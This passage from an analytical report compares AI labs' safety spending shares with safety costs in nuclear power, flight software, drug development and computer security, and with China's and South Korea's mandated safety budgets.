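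A safety share measures very little of this. It would include the staff time spent on strengthening the systems but not the delay, although two weeks of lost training may well have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did. A training run on hold also needs no monitoring, so holding back a dangerous run can reduce what a lab spends on safety. Anyone judging a lab by its safety share should also ask about delays.

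### Counting papers and posts

Outsiders who can't see a lab's computing records can still count what it publishes. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the DeepMind index started in 2023. Finke gave the titles to Google's Gemini Flash 3 and asked how likely each one was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classed each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share had changed.

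The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the samples are small, and the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year, and it classifies both by title alone.

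A commenter on Finke's cross-post of the analysis raised a more serious objection. Frontier labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better language model, but they publish a good deal of their safety work. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capability projects. Safety is then 10 percent of its projects but 47 percent of its publications (8/17). If the lab starts publishing less of its capability work, safety's share of publications rises further, even though the research hasn't changed. Finke replied that the successful capability results would surely come out after six months or so, and the commenter answered that they mostly don't.

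Other errors have the opposite effect. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program missed, so the count understates Anthropic's safety output and may have produced some of the decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its language models, which lowers its safety share. Because there are errors in both directions and their sizes are unknown, publication counts are a poor guide to which lab does the most safety work. They might show a change within one lab if its publication policy stays the same.

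### Staff, job postings and grades

Staff counts avoid the secrecy problem if the lab or an insider provides them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people there were working on the safety of highly capable AI, down from about 30. This was one person's estimate for one kind of safety work, and it is too old to describe OpenAI now. Job postings are easier to collect, but they record the hiring a lab hopes to do, and one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

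Finke considers the AI Safety Index a much better measure than a count of publications. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, produces the index by asking a panel of experts to grade companies using public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. The summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), each got an F.

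The index's grades can't be converted into safety shares, though it covers more labs than any other measure here and a lab's conduct matters more than its budget for many purposes. A company can raise its grade by publishing a good policy on dangerous capabilities, which may take a few people a few months. It can also spend heavily on safety research without raising its grade if the panel never hears about the work.

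### The labs with no figure

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are much harder to assess. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each report research and development spending for the whole company, so the totals include work on products such as phones and headsets. Denain and Wu hope that share listings by OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's owner, will provide better data on compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai have already listed their shares, and Epoch AI could divide their spending only into research compute, compute for customers, staff and other costs. A listing may therefore provide a reliable total without showing how much of it goes to safety.

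The table shows what each figure measures and what one can reasonably compare it with.

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Source | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Safety research as a share of Anthropic's research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, reported by IT之家 | A proposed share of research compute, or another lab's share with the same exclusions |
| 12% | The same, for AI-led research only | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, reported by IT之家 | Another lab's AI-led research |
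| 20% mark-up (17% share) | Monitoring cost on the work OpenAI's system covers | August 2026 | OpenAI, reported by Constantin | Another lab's monitoring overhead on similar work |
| 40%, 21% and 5% | Customers' share of compute spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai | Parts or all of 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI | One another, roughly |
| Rising or falling share | Safety's share of publications at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2016–2025 at the longest | Finke | The same lab in another year, if its publication policy hasn't changed |
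| C+ to F | Experts' view of seven companies' conduct | Summer 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Other grades in the same edition |

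## What nuclear power, aviation, medicine and computer security spend on safety

Anthropic's 6 percent looks small next to the figures people quote for older industries: 20 to 30 percent of the cost of building a nuclear plant, half or more of the cost of flight software, and 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug. A few of these figures are based on decent data, but others are repeated with little evidence. They also measure different things at different stages, so a drug company can report a much larger safety share than a bank without being any more careful.

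### The claim about nuclear plants

The nuclear figure comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). In it, ptd claimed that safety protocols and procedures often account for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost "at the lower bound", and took the midpoint, 25 percent, as a target for the share of compute AI labs should devote to safety.

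The wording is a bit odd, because capital cost is the cost of building a plant, while procedures are largely an operating cost, since staff mostly follow them after the plant opens. And if 20 to 30 percent is a lower bound, a typical plant spends more, so the midpoint of 25 percent is too low.

ptd cites two documents. One is record 4833760 at OSTI, the US Department of Energy's archive of technical reports, and ptd gives no page number or quotation. OSTI records with numbers in that range mostly date from before the late 1970s, so this one probably predates the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the rules that followed it. Even if it contains the figure, it would describe an older generation of plants.

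The other document summarizes answers from companies that want to sell small reactors in Europe. SNETP, a European association of nuclear companies and research bodies, lists it as an appendix to a supply chain study, so its main purpose probably wasn't to measure safety spending. ptd points to one answer, labeled "Hitachi 3b". Nobody had built one of these reactors in Europe when SNETP's members did the study in 2023, so any cost share in that answer would be one vendor's forecast for a planned product, which can't establish what nuclear plants often spend.

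The claim is therefore unconfirmed, though it could still be roughly right. A negotiator who wants to use it should ask for the exact passage, the plant it describes and the definition of safety it uses.

### What a safety total would have to include

Nuclear companies sort their equipment by safety, but that doesn't make their safety spending easy to calculate. GAIN's *Supplying the Nuclear Industry*, a guide from a US government program that supports reactor developers, explains that every component is classified as either safety-related or not. Suppliers of safety-related components must prove that they meet strict manufacturing standards. They can do this by running a quality assurance program that satisfies federal rules or through "commercial grade dedication", a process for showing that an ordinary commercial part is suitable for safety use.

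But this classification is for quality control, and adding up what the safety-related components cost wouldn't give the cost of safety. The pipes that carry cooling water through the reactor are safety-related because a break could cause an accident, but a plant with no safety rules would still need them.

In an invented example, a plant costs 100 units to build. The containment building and emergency cooling cost 10 and have no use except safety. Other safety-related equipment costs 30, of which 10 pays for the extra quality and paperwork that safety requires. The remaining 60 goes to things like the turbine and the cooling tower. The safety share is 40 percent if we count all safety-related equipment, 10 percent if we count only equipment whose main purpose is safety, and 20 percent if we add the extra quality and paperwork to that 10. Someone could therefore honestly arrive at 20 to 30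 percent, and someone else could get a very different number for the same plant.

Newer reactor designs make safety spending harder to measure. Passive safety systems cool a reactor by means such as gravity instead of powered pumps. Stewart (2022), in an MIT thesis on reactor costs, found that these systems usually needed expensive new structures, which offset the savings on electrical and other equipment. A count of spending on pumps and generators alone would show safety spending falling, although much of the money had moved to concrete. Eurostat's statisticians have the same trouble measuring spending on pollution control when factories build it into the whole process.

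Stewart also found that builders who used the same design repeatedly could cut its capital cost by 30 to 45 percent as they learned. If safety accounts for 25 percent of the original cost and builders cut the total by 30 percent without changing what they spend on safety, safety's share rises to 36 percent (25/70).

Safety's share of a plant's cost also depends on how interest is counted. A plant earns nothing until it opens, so a long delay can add a great deal of interest to the final bill. Suppose a plant costs 100 units before interest, 25 of them for safety, and a dispute over safety rules raises the interest from 20 units to 40. Safety's share of the final bill is 18 percent (25/140) if none of the interest counts as safety spending, and 32 percent (45/140) if the extra 20 units do.

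Capital is also only part of what a plant spends. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) puts it at about 60 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, with the rest going to fuel, operation and maintenance. That figure is older than its date suggests, since the foreword looks ahead to "the next millennium", but a 2017 Idaho National Laboratory review also described the cost of nuclear power as mainly initial capital. If capital is 60 percent of the cost and safety is 25 percent of capital, safety in construction is 15 percent of the cost of the electricity. The total safety share would also depend on how much of the other 40 percent went to safety.

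### Running costs and the response to Fukushima

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) has the best public figures on the cost of running US nuclear plants. The institute is the industry's trade association, but the data come from the plants' cost reports, which a group of utilities collects for comparison. Generating a megawatt-hour cost $31.76 on average in 2023, 0.9 percent less than in 2022 and nearly 40 percent less than in 2012, after adjusting for inflation.

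The institute divides this cost into capital, fuel and operations, none of which is a measure of safety. Capital here means yearly spending on existing plants, such as replacing worn-out parts, not their original construction. Operations include guards and emergency planning, which are clearly for safety, along with engineers and maintenance crews who keep the plant both safe and running. Operators would pay for much of that maintenance anyway to avoid costly shutdowns.

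Spending after the Fukushima accident of 2011 is easier to isolate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for losing all power, to fit stronger vents on some reactors and to install better instruments on the pools that hold used fuel. The industry estimates that its response cost about $4 billion, or around $40 million per reactor. Spread over five years and roughly 800 million megawatt-hours a year, that is about $1 per megawatt-hour, or about 2 percent of 2012 generating costs, which were a little over $50 per megawatt-hour. This is a decent estimate of what one set of new safety measures cost, but it leaves out what the plants were already spending on safety.

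The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimated the ongoing cost of regulation at $7.4 million to $15.5 million per plant a year, mostly for paperwork. The forum is a center-right think tank that generally wants less regulation. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time costs about $250 million a year at the 2023 average. Adjusted for inflation, the forum's range is about 4 to 8 percent of that. Many US plants have two reactors, which would roughly halve the share. So 2 to 8 percent is a reasonable range for the cost of complying with regulators, but not for total safety spending, because paperwork is a small part of what keeps a reactor safe.

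The forum also found $15.7 billion of regulatory liabilities in company accounts, or $219 million per plant. These are mostly long-term waste disposal costs. Companies have decades to pay them, so dividing the $219 million by one year's running costs would give a meaningless safety share of nearly 90 percent.

Averages for working plants also omit the plants that closed. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* examines how owners choose between repairing an old reactor and retiring it. If an expensive safety upgrade leads an owner to retire a plant, that plant drops out of the average and the industry's costs appear to fall. Closures may explain part of the 40 percent drop since 2012, because Idaho National Laboratory reported that cheap natural gas was forcing plants to close before their licenses expired.

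### Safety rules and rising construction costs

US nuclear plants became far more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s. Some writers have argued that safety rules caused nearly all of the increase. If so, comparing the costs of old and new plants would show roughly what the rules cost.

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who strongly supported nuclear power, wrote in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. If he is right, the new requirements account for 29 percent of the steel in the later plants (41/141), 21 percent of the concrete, 33 percent of the piping and 26 percent of the cable. These shares are close to the 20 to 30 percent claim, but they cover only materials and leave out whatever safety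 equipment the earlier plants already had.

Cohen also wrote that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation, which would make the new rules responsible for three quarters of the cost. The rules account for a quarter of the materials. The rest of their share of the cost comes from labor, delay and interest, which are the hardest costs to attribute to any one cause.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that growing safety regulation required more materials and labor in these decades. In the worst cases, rules changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But the institute finds the effect of regulation difficult to separate from that of bad management and design decisions. It also points out that experience justified some of the rules, such as those that followed a 1975 fire in a cable room at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

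Rework shows why money spent is a poor measure of safety gained. A builder who installs a plant's cables, rips them out and installs them again to a new standard pays for two sets, but only the second makes the plant safer. The same safety would have cost much less if the builder had known the standard from the start.

A 2020 study in the journal *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the increase. They built a cost model from five decades of data and found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

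This matters because inefficient construction alone can raise a plant's safety share. The containment building is about the purest safety spending a plant has. If it costs 10 units out of 100 and poor productivity doubles that to 20, its share rises to 18 percent (20/110), although the building is no safer than before.

Plants under the same federal regulator also turned out very differently. The cover of a 1984 report by OTA, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, showed a reactor in Washington State whose owners had stopped work at 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion. But OTA stressed that other US plants were very successful and produced reliable, low-cost electricity. Federal safety rules alone can't explain such a big difference, although plants that started later did face more of them.

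More recent work often leaves the regulator out. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) model who causes cost overruns at nuclear plants and who receives the extra money, dividing both among equipment suppliers, construction subcontractors, the design and management team, and creditors. This is useful for writing a contract, but the model's categories can't be used to calculate how much of an overrun is due to safety, because a late design change could be attributed to the design team whether a safety rule or a mistake caused it.

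The evidence suggests that safety rules made nuclear plants much more expensive to build, and that management, delays and poor productivity probably added at least as much to the cost. Nobody has reliably estimated what share of a finished plant's cost goes to safety.

### Spending that bought little safety

Some critics think much of the money was wasted. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, argues that federal safety standards led to "costly overdesign" because regulators were cautious (AIER 2026). The American Action Forum found that ongoing regulatory costs are mostly for paperwork, which also suggests waste. But paperwork can be useful. For example, a record of who inspected a weld makes it harder to skip the inspection.

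A more technical version of the argument concerns radiation. US regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level (the linear no-threshold model). They also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Under these two principles, reducing a dose further always counts as a benefit, so how much a plant spends depends on what the regulator thinks is reasonable. If very small doses do no harm, spending money to reduce them further has no benefit.

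Even if the model is right, some dose reductions cost too much. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates a proposed rule, it values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, under its recent guidance. A person-rem is a unit of total dose, added up over everyone exposed. At that price, a $1 million shield is worth building if it prevents about 192 person-rem or more, but not if it prevents only 10. A critic who calls a rule overdesign should be able to do this calculation for it.

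The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defends both principles. The institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, argues that AI labs' claims that they urgently need electricity have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider well-established approaches. The institute is right to be suspicious of the timing, since a company's hurry to get power isn't evidence about how much radiation harms people. But this doesn't show that the existing rules are worth their cost.

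Overly strict safety rules can also harm people outside the plant. Kemp and Van Doren (2022) observe in *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* that high capital costs have historically kept nuclear power from competing with fossil fuels. If a safety rule makes a nuclear plant too expensive and a utility burns coal instead, the added air pollution may kill more people than the rule saves.

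The growth of the reactor fleet is a good reply to some of this criticism. *Economics of nuclear power*, published by What is Nuclear, describes how owners had to add safety equipment to early reactors as the industry gained experience, and cites the analyst Charles Komanoff's view that the size of the fleet was the strongest driver of costs. As a country builds more reactors, more people live near one, and the chance of an accident somewhere goes up. A country that goes from 10 reactors to 100 has to make each one ten times safer to keep its national accident rate the same. The extra spending per plant would then make each plant much safer, even if the number of accidents never fell.

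The Cato Institute concludes that nobody knows whether the added regulation was cost-effective. That seems right for the regulations as a whole. Some rules were almost certainly worth their cost and others were almost certainly a waste, but the safety share of capital cost would count both equally.

### Flight software

People in aviation often say that verification takes half or more of the cost of developing the most critical flight software. Verification means checking that software meets its requirements, through reviews, analysis and tests. The claim is plausible, but it comes mostly from engineers describing their own projects and from companies that sell testing tools or advice. No regulator publishes costs from a representative sample of projects, so the figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

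The certification standard shows why the share might be so high. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels according to what could happen if it fails. Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has no objectives. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and 43 of them concern verification. One of those 43 requires tests to show that every condition in a decision, such as "if the wheels are down and the speed is low", can change the outcome by itself.

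That makes verification 61 percent of the objectives, but the objectives don't all take the same amount of work. A team may meet one with a short document and spend a year on another.

Verification is also a joint cost, since anyone who sells software tests it. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary program costs 100 units, including 30 for testing, and a flight-certified version costs 160, including 90 for verification. Verification is 56 percent of the certified version's cost (90/160), but certification adds only 60 units, or 38 percent (60/160). An airline would pay for some of those 60 units just to keep its flights on time.

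An organization may spend a smaller share of its budget on safety because its tools have improved, rather than because it takes less care. For some flight software, Airbus replaced tests of small pieces of code with mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. If a proof gives the same confidence for half the money, verification's share of the cost falls and the aircraft is just as safe.

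None of this covers the design of the wings and engines, or the cost of flying. The closest figure for operation is maintenance spending, which the airlines' trade association usually puts at around a tenth of operating costs. Maintenance prevents cancellations and protects expensive aircraft as well as preventing accidents, so it adds at most a tenth to the safety share. Crew training and safety management would add more, but there is no reliable estimate of the safety share for aviation as a whole.

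### Medicines

The blog article *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* claims that 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing drugs goes to quality and safety. This estimate includes clinical trials, animal experiments and the overhead of good manufacturing practice. The range is believable with a definition that broad, but much of the spending counted as safety pays for finding out whether the drug works.

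Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen published better data in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2016. They collected the costs of 106 drugs from ten companies and estimated that each approved drug cost $1,395 million in 2013 dollars, including the cost of drugs that failed. Human trials accounted for $965 million, or 69 percent. The other $430 million went to earlier work, such as finding the compound and testing it on animals.

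They also calculated a larger total, $2,558 million, which includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Money spent on the earlier work is tied up longest, so including this return raises that work's share. Trials make up $1,460 million of this total, or 57 percent. Both figures are correct, but anyone quoting one should specify which.

Drug trials test safety and efficacy together, usually on the same patients, so a company can't tell how much of a trial's cost is for each. But the emphasis differs by phase. Phase I trials mainly test what dose is safe, using a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials mainly test whether the drug works in patients, though they also reveal side effects that are too rare to show up in a small group.

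In DiMasi's data, a phase I trial program cost about $25 million on average, and about 12 percent of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. A company therefore had to test roughly 8.5 drugs in phase I for each approval, which cost $214 million, or 15 percent of the $1,395 million. This is the best figure for trials whose main purpose is safety, but it leaves out animal safety tests and the safety work in later trials.

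The 69 percent also includes trials that a company would run even without a regulator, because few doctors would prescribe an expensive drug without evidence that it works. Under the extra-cost rule, safety's share would be well below 69 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

The companies gave DiMasi's team their figures in confidence, so other researchers can't check them, and the research center behind the study received funding from drug companies. Critics have argued that the study overestimates the total cost. The split between trials and earlier work is probably more reliable than the total, because an error that inflates both parts by the same percentage doesn't change the split. But the drugs in the study entered human trials between 1995 and 2007, so the split may have changed since.

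### Computer security

Computer security is the only one of these fields where organizations routinely report their safety budget as a percentage, usually of their spending on information technology (IT). Several groups survey them every year.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 1,350 organizations for its 2024 report on investment and found that information security made up 9 percent of IT investment, up from 7.1 percent in the previous edition. This is probably the best figure for Europe, because ENISA is a public body with nothing to sell and its survey covered every member state. The survey concentrated on sectors that EU security law covers, such as energy, banking and health, and other companies may spend less.

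Many people in North America use a survey by IANS Research, which sells advice to heads of security, and Artico Search, which recruits them. Its 2025 edition put security at 10.9 percent of IT spending, down from 11.9 percent in 2024. The share fell because IT budgets grew faster than security budgets, which rose by about 4 percent. The previous edition had put the 2024 share at 13.2 percent, not 11.9, which suggests that neither figure is precise.

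Hiscox, which sells insurance against cyberattacks, reported a much higher share in 2022, finding that the companies it surveyed spent 23 percent of their IT budgets on security. The mix of companies and the wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Hiscox also has an interest in making security spending look large, as do IANS and Artico, though this doesn't prove that any of them distorted the results.

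These surveys mostly count staff, software and outside services with "security" in the name, so they miss the time ordinary programmers spend fixing dangerous flaws. Some companies pay for security out of the IT budget and others pay for it separately, so the IT budget they divide by doesn't always include security. An organization with an IT budget of 100 and a separate security budget of 10 would report 10 percent, although security is 9.1 percent of the combined total.

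IT is also only part of a company's spending. If a retailer spends 3 percent of its revenue on IT and 10 percent of its IT budget on security, it spends 0.3 percent of its revenue on security. A software company that spends 30 percent of its revenue on IT could report the same 10 percent while spending 3 percent of its revenue on security.

### The four industries in common terms

The table gives each figure as both a share and a mark-up. The trust column covers whether each number is accurate for what it measures. An accurate number may still be a poor measure of safety, as with the cost of drug trials.

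| Industry and stage | Share | Mark-up | What it counts | Divided by | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, construction | 20–30% | 25–43% | "Safety protocols and procedures", undefined | Capital cost | Very little: ptd's claim is unconfirmed |
| Nuclear power, operation | 2–8% | 2–9% | Regulatory compliance, mostly paperwork | Yearly generating cost | Somewhat: a rough calculation from two sources, which omits most safety work |
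| Nuclear power, after Fukushima | About 2% | About 2% | US upgrades in response to the accident | Generating cost over about five years | Somewhat: the industry's own total, for one set of measures |
| Aviation, design of critical software | Half or more | 100% or more | Verification | Software development cost | Little: a rule of thumb with no public data behind it |
| Aviation as a whole | No reliable figure | – | – | – | – |
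| Medicines, all human trials | 57–69% | 133–224% | Tests of both safety and efficacy | Development cost, with or without the cost of capital | Fairly well for older drugs, though outsiders can't check the data |
| Medicines, phase I trials only | 15% | 18% | Trials mainly about safety and dose | Development cost, without the cost of capital | Fairly well, with the same limits |
| Computer security, operation | 9–11% | 10–12% | Security staff, software and services | IT spending | Fairly well as a typical range, but one insurer found 23% |

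## Laws that fix a minimum safety budget

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines mostly tell companies what standard to meet and leave them to work out what it costs. Some governments also fix a budget. China makes firms in hazardous trades set aside money for safety, and South Korea does the same for construction projects. In Hong Kong, the government pays its builders separately for safety work, under a contract condition rather than a law. All the rates are far below the one-third share proposed for AI. The highest is 5 percent of revenue, which applies only to the first 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) that a Chinese firm earns from military explosives and similar products.

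### China's safety funds

China's finance and emergency management ministries issued the current rules, *关于印发《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》的通知* (2022), on 21 November 2022. They took effect that day, replacing a 2012 version. An official commentary, *《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》解读*, cites article 23 of the Work Safety Law as the legal basis. A copy of the commentary posted in April 2026 still explains the 2022 rules, so they are probably still in force.

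Each firm sets money aside at a fixed rate, books it as a cost, and may spend it only on improving safety. The table gives the main rates.

| Trade | Charged on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Tonnes mined | 5 yuan for open-pit mines, 15 to 50 yuan for underground mines |
| Other mining | Tonnes of ore | 2 yuan for small quarries, up to 25 yuan for nuclear-industry mines |
| Oil and gas | Output | 20 yuan per tonne of oil, 7.5 yuan per 1,000 cubic meters of gas |
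| Construction | Project cost | 1.5% for roads and ports, 3% for buildings, 3.5% for mines |
| Hazardous chemicals | Last year's revenue | 4.5%, falling to 0.2% |
| Transport | Last year's revenue | 1% for ordinary freight, 1.5% for passengers, pipelines and dangerous goods |
| Metal smelting and rolling | Last year's revenue | 3%, falling to 0.05% |
| Machinery | Last year's revenue | 2.35%, falling to 0.05% |
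| Fireworks | Last year's revenue | 4%, falling to 2.5% |
| Civil explosives | Last year's revenue | 4%, falling to 0.2% |
| Military explosives and propellants | Last year's military revenue | 5%, falling to 0.5% |
| Power generation | Last year's revenue | 3%, falling to 0.2% |

The ministries don't explain how they chose these numbers. The rates follow hazard to some extent, since a coal mine prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock sets aside ten times as much per tonne as an open-pit mine. The rates probably fall as revenue rises because some safety costs are fixed. A small chemical plant needs gas detectors and an emergency plan just as a large one does, and they take up a larger share of its revenue.

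A charge per tonne has the advantage that it doesn't depend on prices. A mine that digs the same amount of coal sets aside the same money even if the price halves. When the charge is based on revenue, as it is for chemicals, a fall in price shrinks next year's safety money, although the storage tanks are as dangerous as before.

### The amount for one chemical firm

A lithium-salt producer listed in Shenzhen has published its internal rules, *安全生产费用财务管理办法* (2023), which use the ministries' scale for hazardous chemicals. Each rate applies only to the revenue within its bracket, as in an income tax. Suppose a similar firm had revenue of 2 billion yuan last year.

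| Slice of revenue (million yuan) | Rate | Amount (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 4.5% | 0.450 |
| Next 90 | 2.25% | 2.025 |
| Next 900 | 0.55% | 4.950 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.000 |
| Total: 2,000 | 0.47% | 9.425 |

The firm sets aside 9.425 million yuan over the year, or about 785,000 a month. A firm with 100 million yuan of revenue would set aside 2.5 percent of that revenue, and one with 20 billion would set aside only 0.23 percent.

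The rules that apply to the chemical producer also cover mining. If the firm dug a million tonnes of ore from an underground metal mine, it would have to set aside another 15 million yuan, more than it must set aside for its chemicals.

A firm with several businesses can reduce the amount it must set aside for safety by mixing their accounts. A firm with separate accounts applies each business's own scale, while a firm that can't account for them separately applies the scale of its biggest business to everything. For example, a firm that earns 550 million yuan from machinery and 450 million from hazardous chemicals must set aside 6.9 million yuan with separate accounts, but only 3.6 million with mixed accounts.

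### Permitted uses and unspent money

Each trade has its own list of permitted uses. The list for chemical firms includes:

- safety equipment, its upkeep and its testing
- emergency teams, plans and drills
- monitoring of major hazards, and fixing the ones that inspections find
- protective gear, training, and rewards for workers who report dangers
- inspections, consultants and safety liability insurance
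- new safety technology

The last item is other spending "directly related" to work safety, so the list is effectively open-ended. But the ministries don't let a firm use the fund for wages or benefits, or for the safety equipment that the law already requires in a new plant. Excluding these two big costs makes it harder to pass off ordinary costs as safety spending. It also means that the 0.47 percent understates the firm's full safety share, because it leaves out safety engineers' salaries and the sprinklers the plant was built with.

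Unspent money stays with the firm and carries over to the next year. A firm that spends more than it has set aside must top up the fund. Once the balance reaches three times the previous year's required amount, the firm stops paying in until the balance falls below that level. A firm that spends less than 60 percent of the year's amount must disclose this and send the authorities a written explanation that its board or shareholders have considered.

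The chemical firm could therefore spend only 5.7 million of its 9.4 million yuan each year without having to explain why. Its balance would grow by 3.8 million a year and reach the limit after seven and a half years. After that, it would only have to replace what it spent. The rules' minimum for spending is much weaker than their minimum for saving.

In construction, by contrast, a builder must list the safety money separately in its bid and can't cut it to win the job. The client pays at least half of that money within a month of the start, and the builder returns whatever is unspent at the final settlement. This protects the safety budget during bidding, but having to return unspent money gives the builder a reason to buy anything eligible before the job ends.

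Local emergency management, mine safety and finance departments check the funds. Firms must keep separate accounts and genuine invoices. If a firm breaks the rules, the authorities order it to correct the breach by a deadline and apply the penalties in the Work Safety Law and the Accounting Law. In serious cases, several agencies can punish the firm together.

An inspection form for building sites, attached to a copy of *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* from 2023, has columns for the amounts due, set aside, properly spent and misspent. Those are the right amounts to compare, but there is little public evidence of what inspectors find. Nobody outside the government can say with much confidence how often firms divert the money or whether the funds have reduced injuries.

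### South Korea's construction budget

South Korea has required a safety budget for construction since February 1988. The required amount is a percentage of the cost of materials and direct labor. Since 2025 the rate for buildings has been about 3.1 percent when that cost is under 500 million won (roughly $350,000) and about 2.4 percent when it is 5 billion won or more. Heavy works such as dams and tunnels have higher rates. If materials and direct labor make up 70 percent of a large building's price, the required safety budget is about 1.7 percent of the price.

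The old rates were crude. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2010), in *건설업 산업안전보건관리비의 현황 및 문제점 분석*, reported complaints that the government put very different kinds of work into the same category. The government had also never changed the limits between small, medium and large projects, even though prices had risen a lot since 1988, so inflation alone could move a project into a larger size band with a lower rate.

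The list of permitted uses caused more trouble. Because it was exhaustive, builders feared that an inspector would treat anything missing from it as misuse, even if it plainly made the site safer. They constantly sent the ministry questions, which took officials a lot of time to answer. In 2012 the ministry reversed the approach. It defined eight categories of spending, listed only what was clearly forbidden, and allowed the rest, according to *‘건설업 산업안전보건관리비 계상 및 사용기준’ 개정·시행* (2012), a trade magazine article.

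Earlier rules had also tried to stop relabeling. The text in force before July 2002, which appears in 안전기술's *건설업 산업안전보건관리비 계상 및 사용기준 개정* (2002), barred builders from charging the safety budget for anything already in the project's design, such as a scaffold the engineers had specified. It also limited how much of the budget a company could spend on its own overheads, since head offices could use no more than 500 million won a year, and only if they had a dedicated safety department with at least three staff.

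The client, or a supervisor it appoints, checks how the builder uses the money. The client can take back whatever the builder didn't spend or spent on something else, so it has a financial reason to check. The fine for misuse has been at most about 10 million won (roughly $7,000), which is unlikely to deter a large builder.

The best evidence on whether the budget is big enough comes from Kwon's *중대형 건설현장 산업안전보건관리비 운영현황 및 개정 계상기준 적정성 검토연구*, a study of 144 Korea Land and Housing Corporation sites. Kwon, who works for the corporation, divided each site's safety budget by the number of months it had to last. Civil engineering sites, such as roads and landscaping, consistently had less per month than building sites because their projects cost less and took longer. The rate increases of 2024 and 2025 helped, especially on these sites, but some still ran short.

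Suppose two sites each have a safety budget of 200 million won, but one project lasts 20 months and the other lasts 40. The shorter project has 10 million won a month and the longer one has 5 million. A safety manager costs about the same each month on either site, so the longer project may have little left for guardrails. Kwon recommends adjusting the budget for a project's length and delays. This is sensible, but the study measures money rather than injuries, so it doesn't show how many accidents the extra money would prevent.

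Lee and colleagues credit the scheme with a large part in reducing construction injuries. They may be right, but the rule covers nearly every site, so there is no obvious comparison group. Recent company figures show no consistent link between injury rates and total safety spending, which is a broader measure than the required budget. Na (2026), in *돈 쏟았지만 성과는 제각각…건설사 협력사 재해율 '희비'*, looked at the ten largest builders. Hyundai Engineering & Construction spent 7.6 percent more on safety in 2025 than in 2024, but its subcontractors' lost-time injury rate rose from 2.8 to 3.8. IPARK Hyundai Development cut its safety spending by a quarter and nearly tripled its site inspections, and its subcontractors' accident rate fell by half. One year at two companies proves little, especially since a company may spend more because it has taken on more dangerous work.

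South Korea is adding fines and disclosure rules to its safety budget requirement. On 1 October 2026 its parliament passed a law allowing fines of up to 5 percent of operating profit when a company's safety violations kill three or more workers within a year (Kim Min-ji 2026, *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*). The fines are for deaths, not underspending, so a company that spent its whole safety budget could still be fined. From June 2027, companies with at least 500 employees and larger construction companies must publish their injury records and safety spending (Kim Yong-hoon 2026, *500인 이상 기업·1200억 이상 건설사, 내년 6월 ‘안전보건 성적표’ 공개*), which should make comparisons like Na's easier to do properly.

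### Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme

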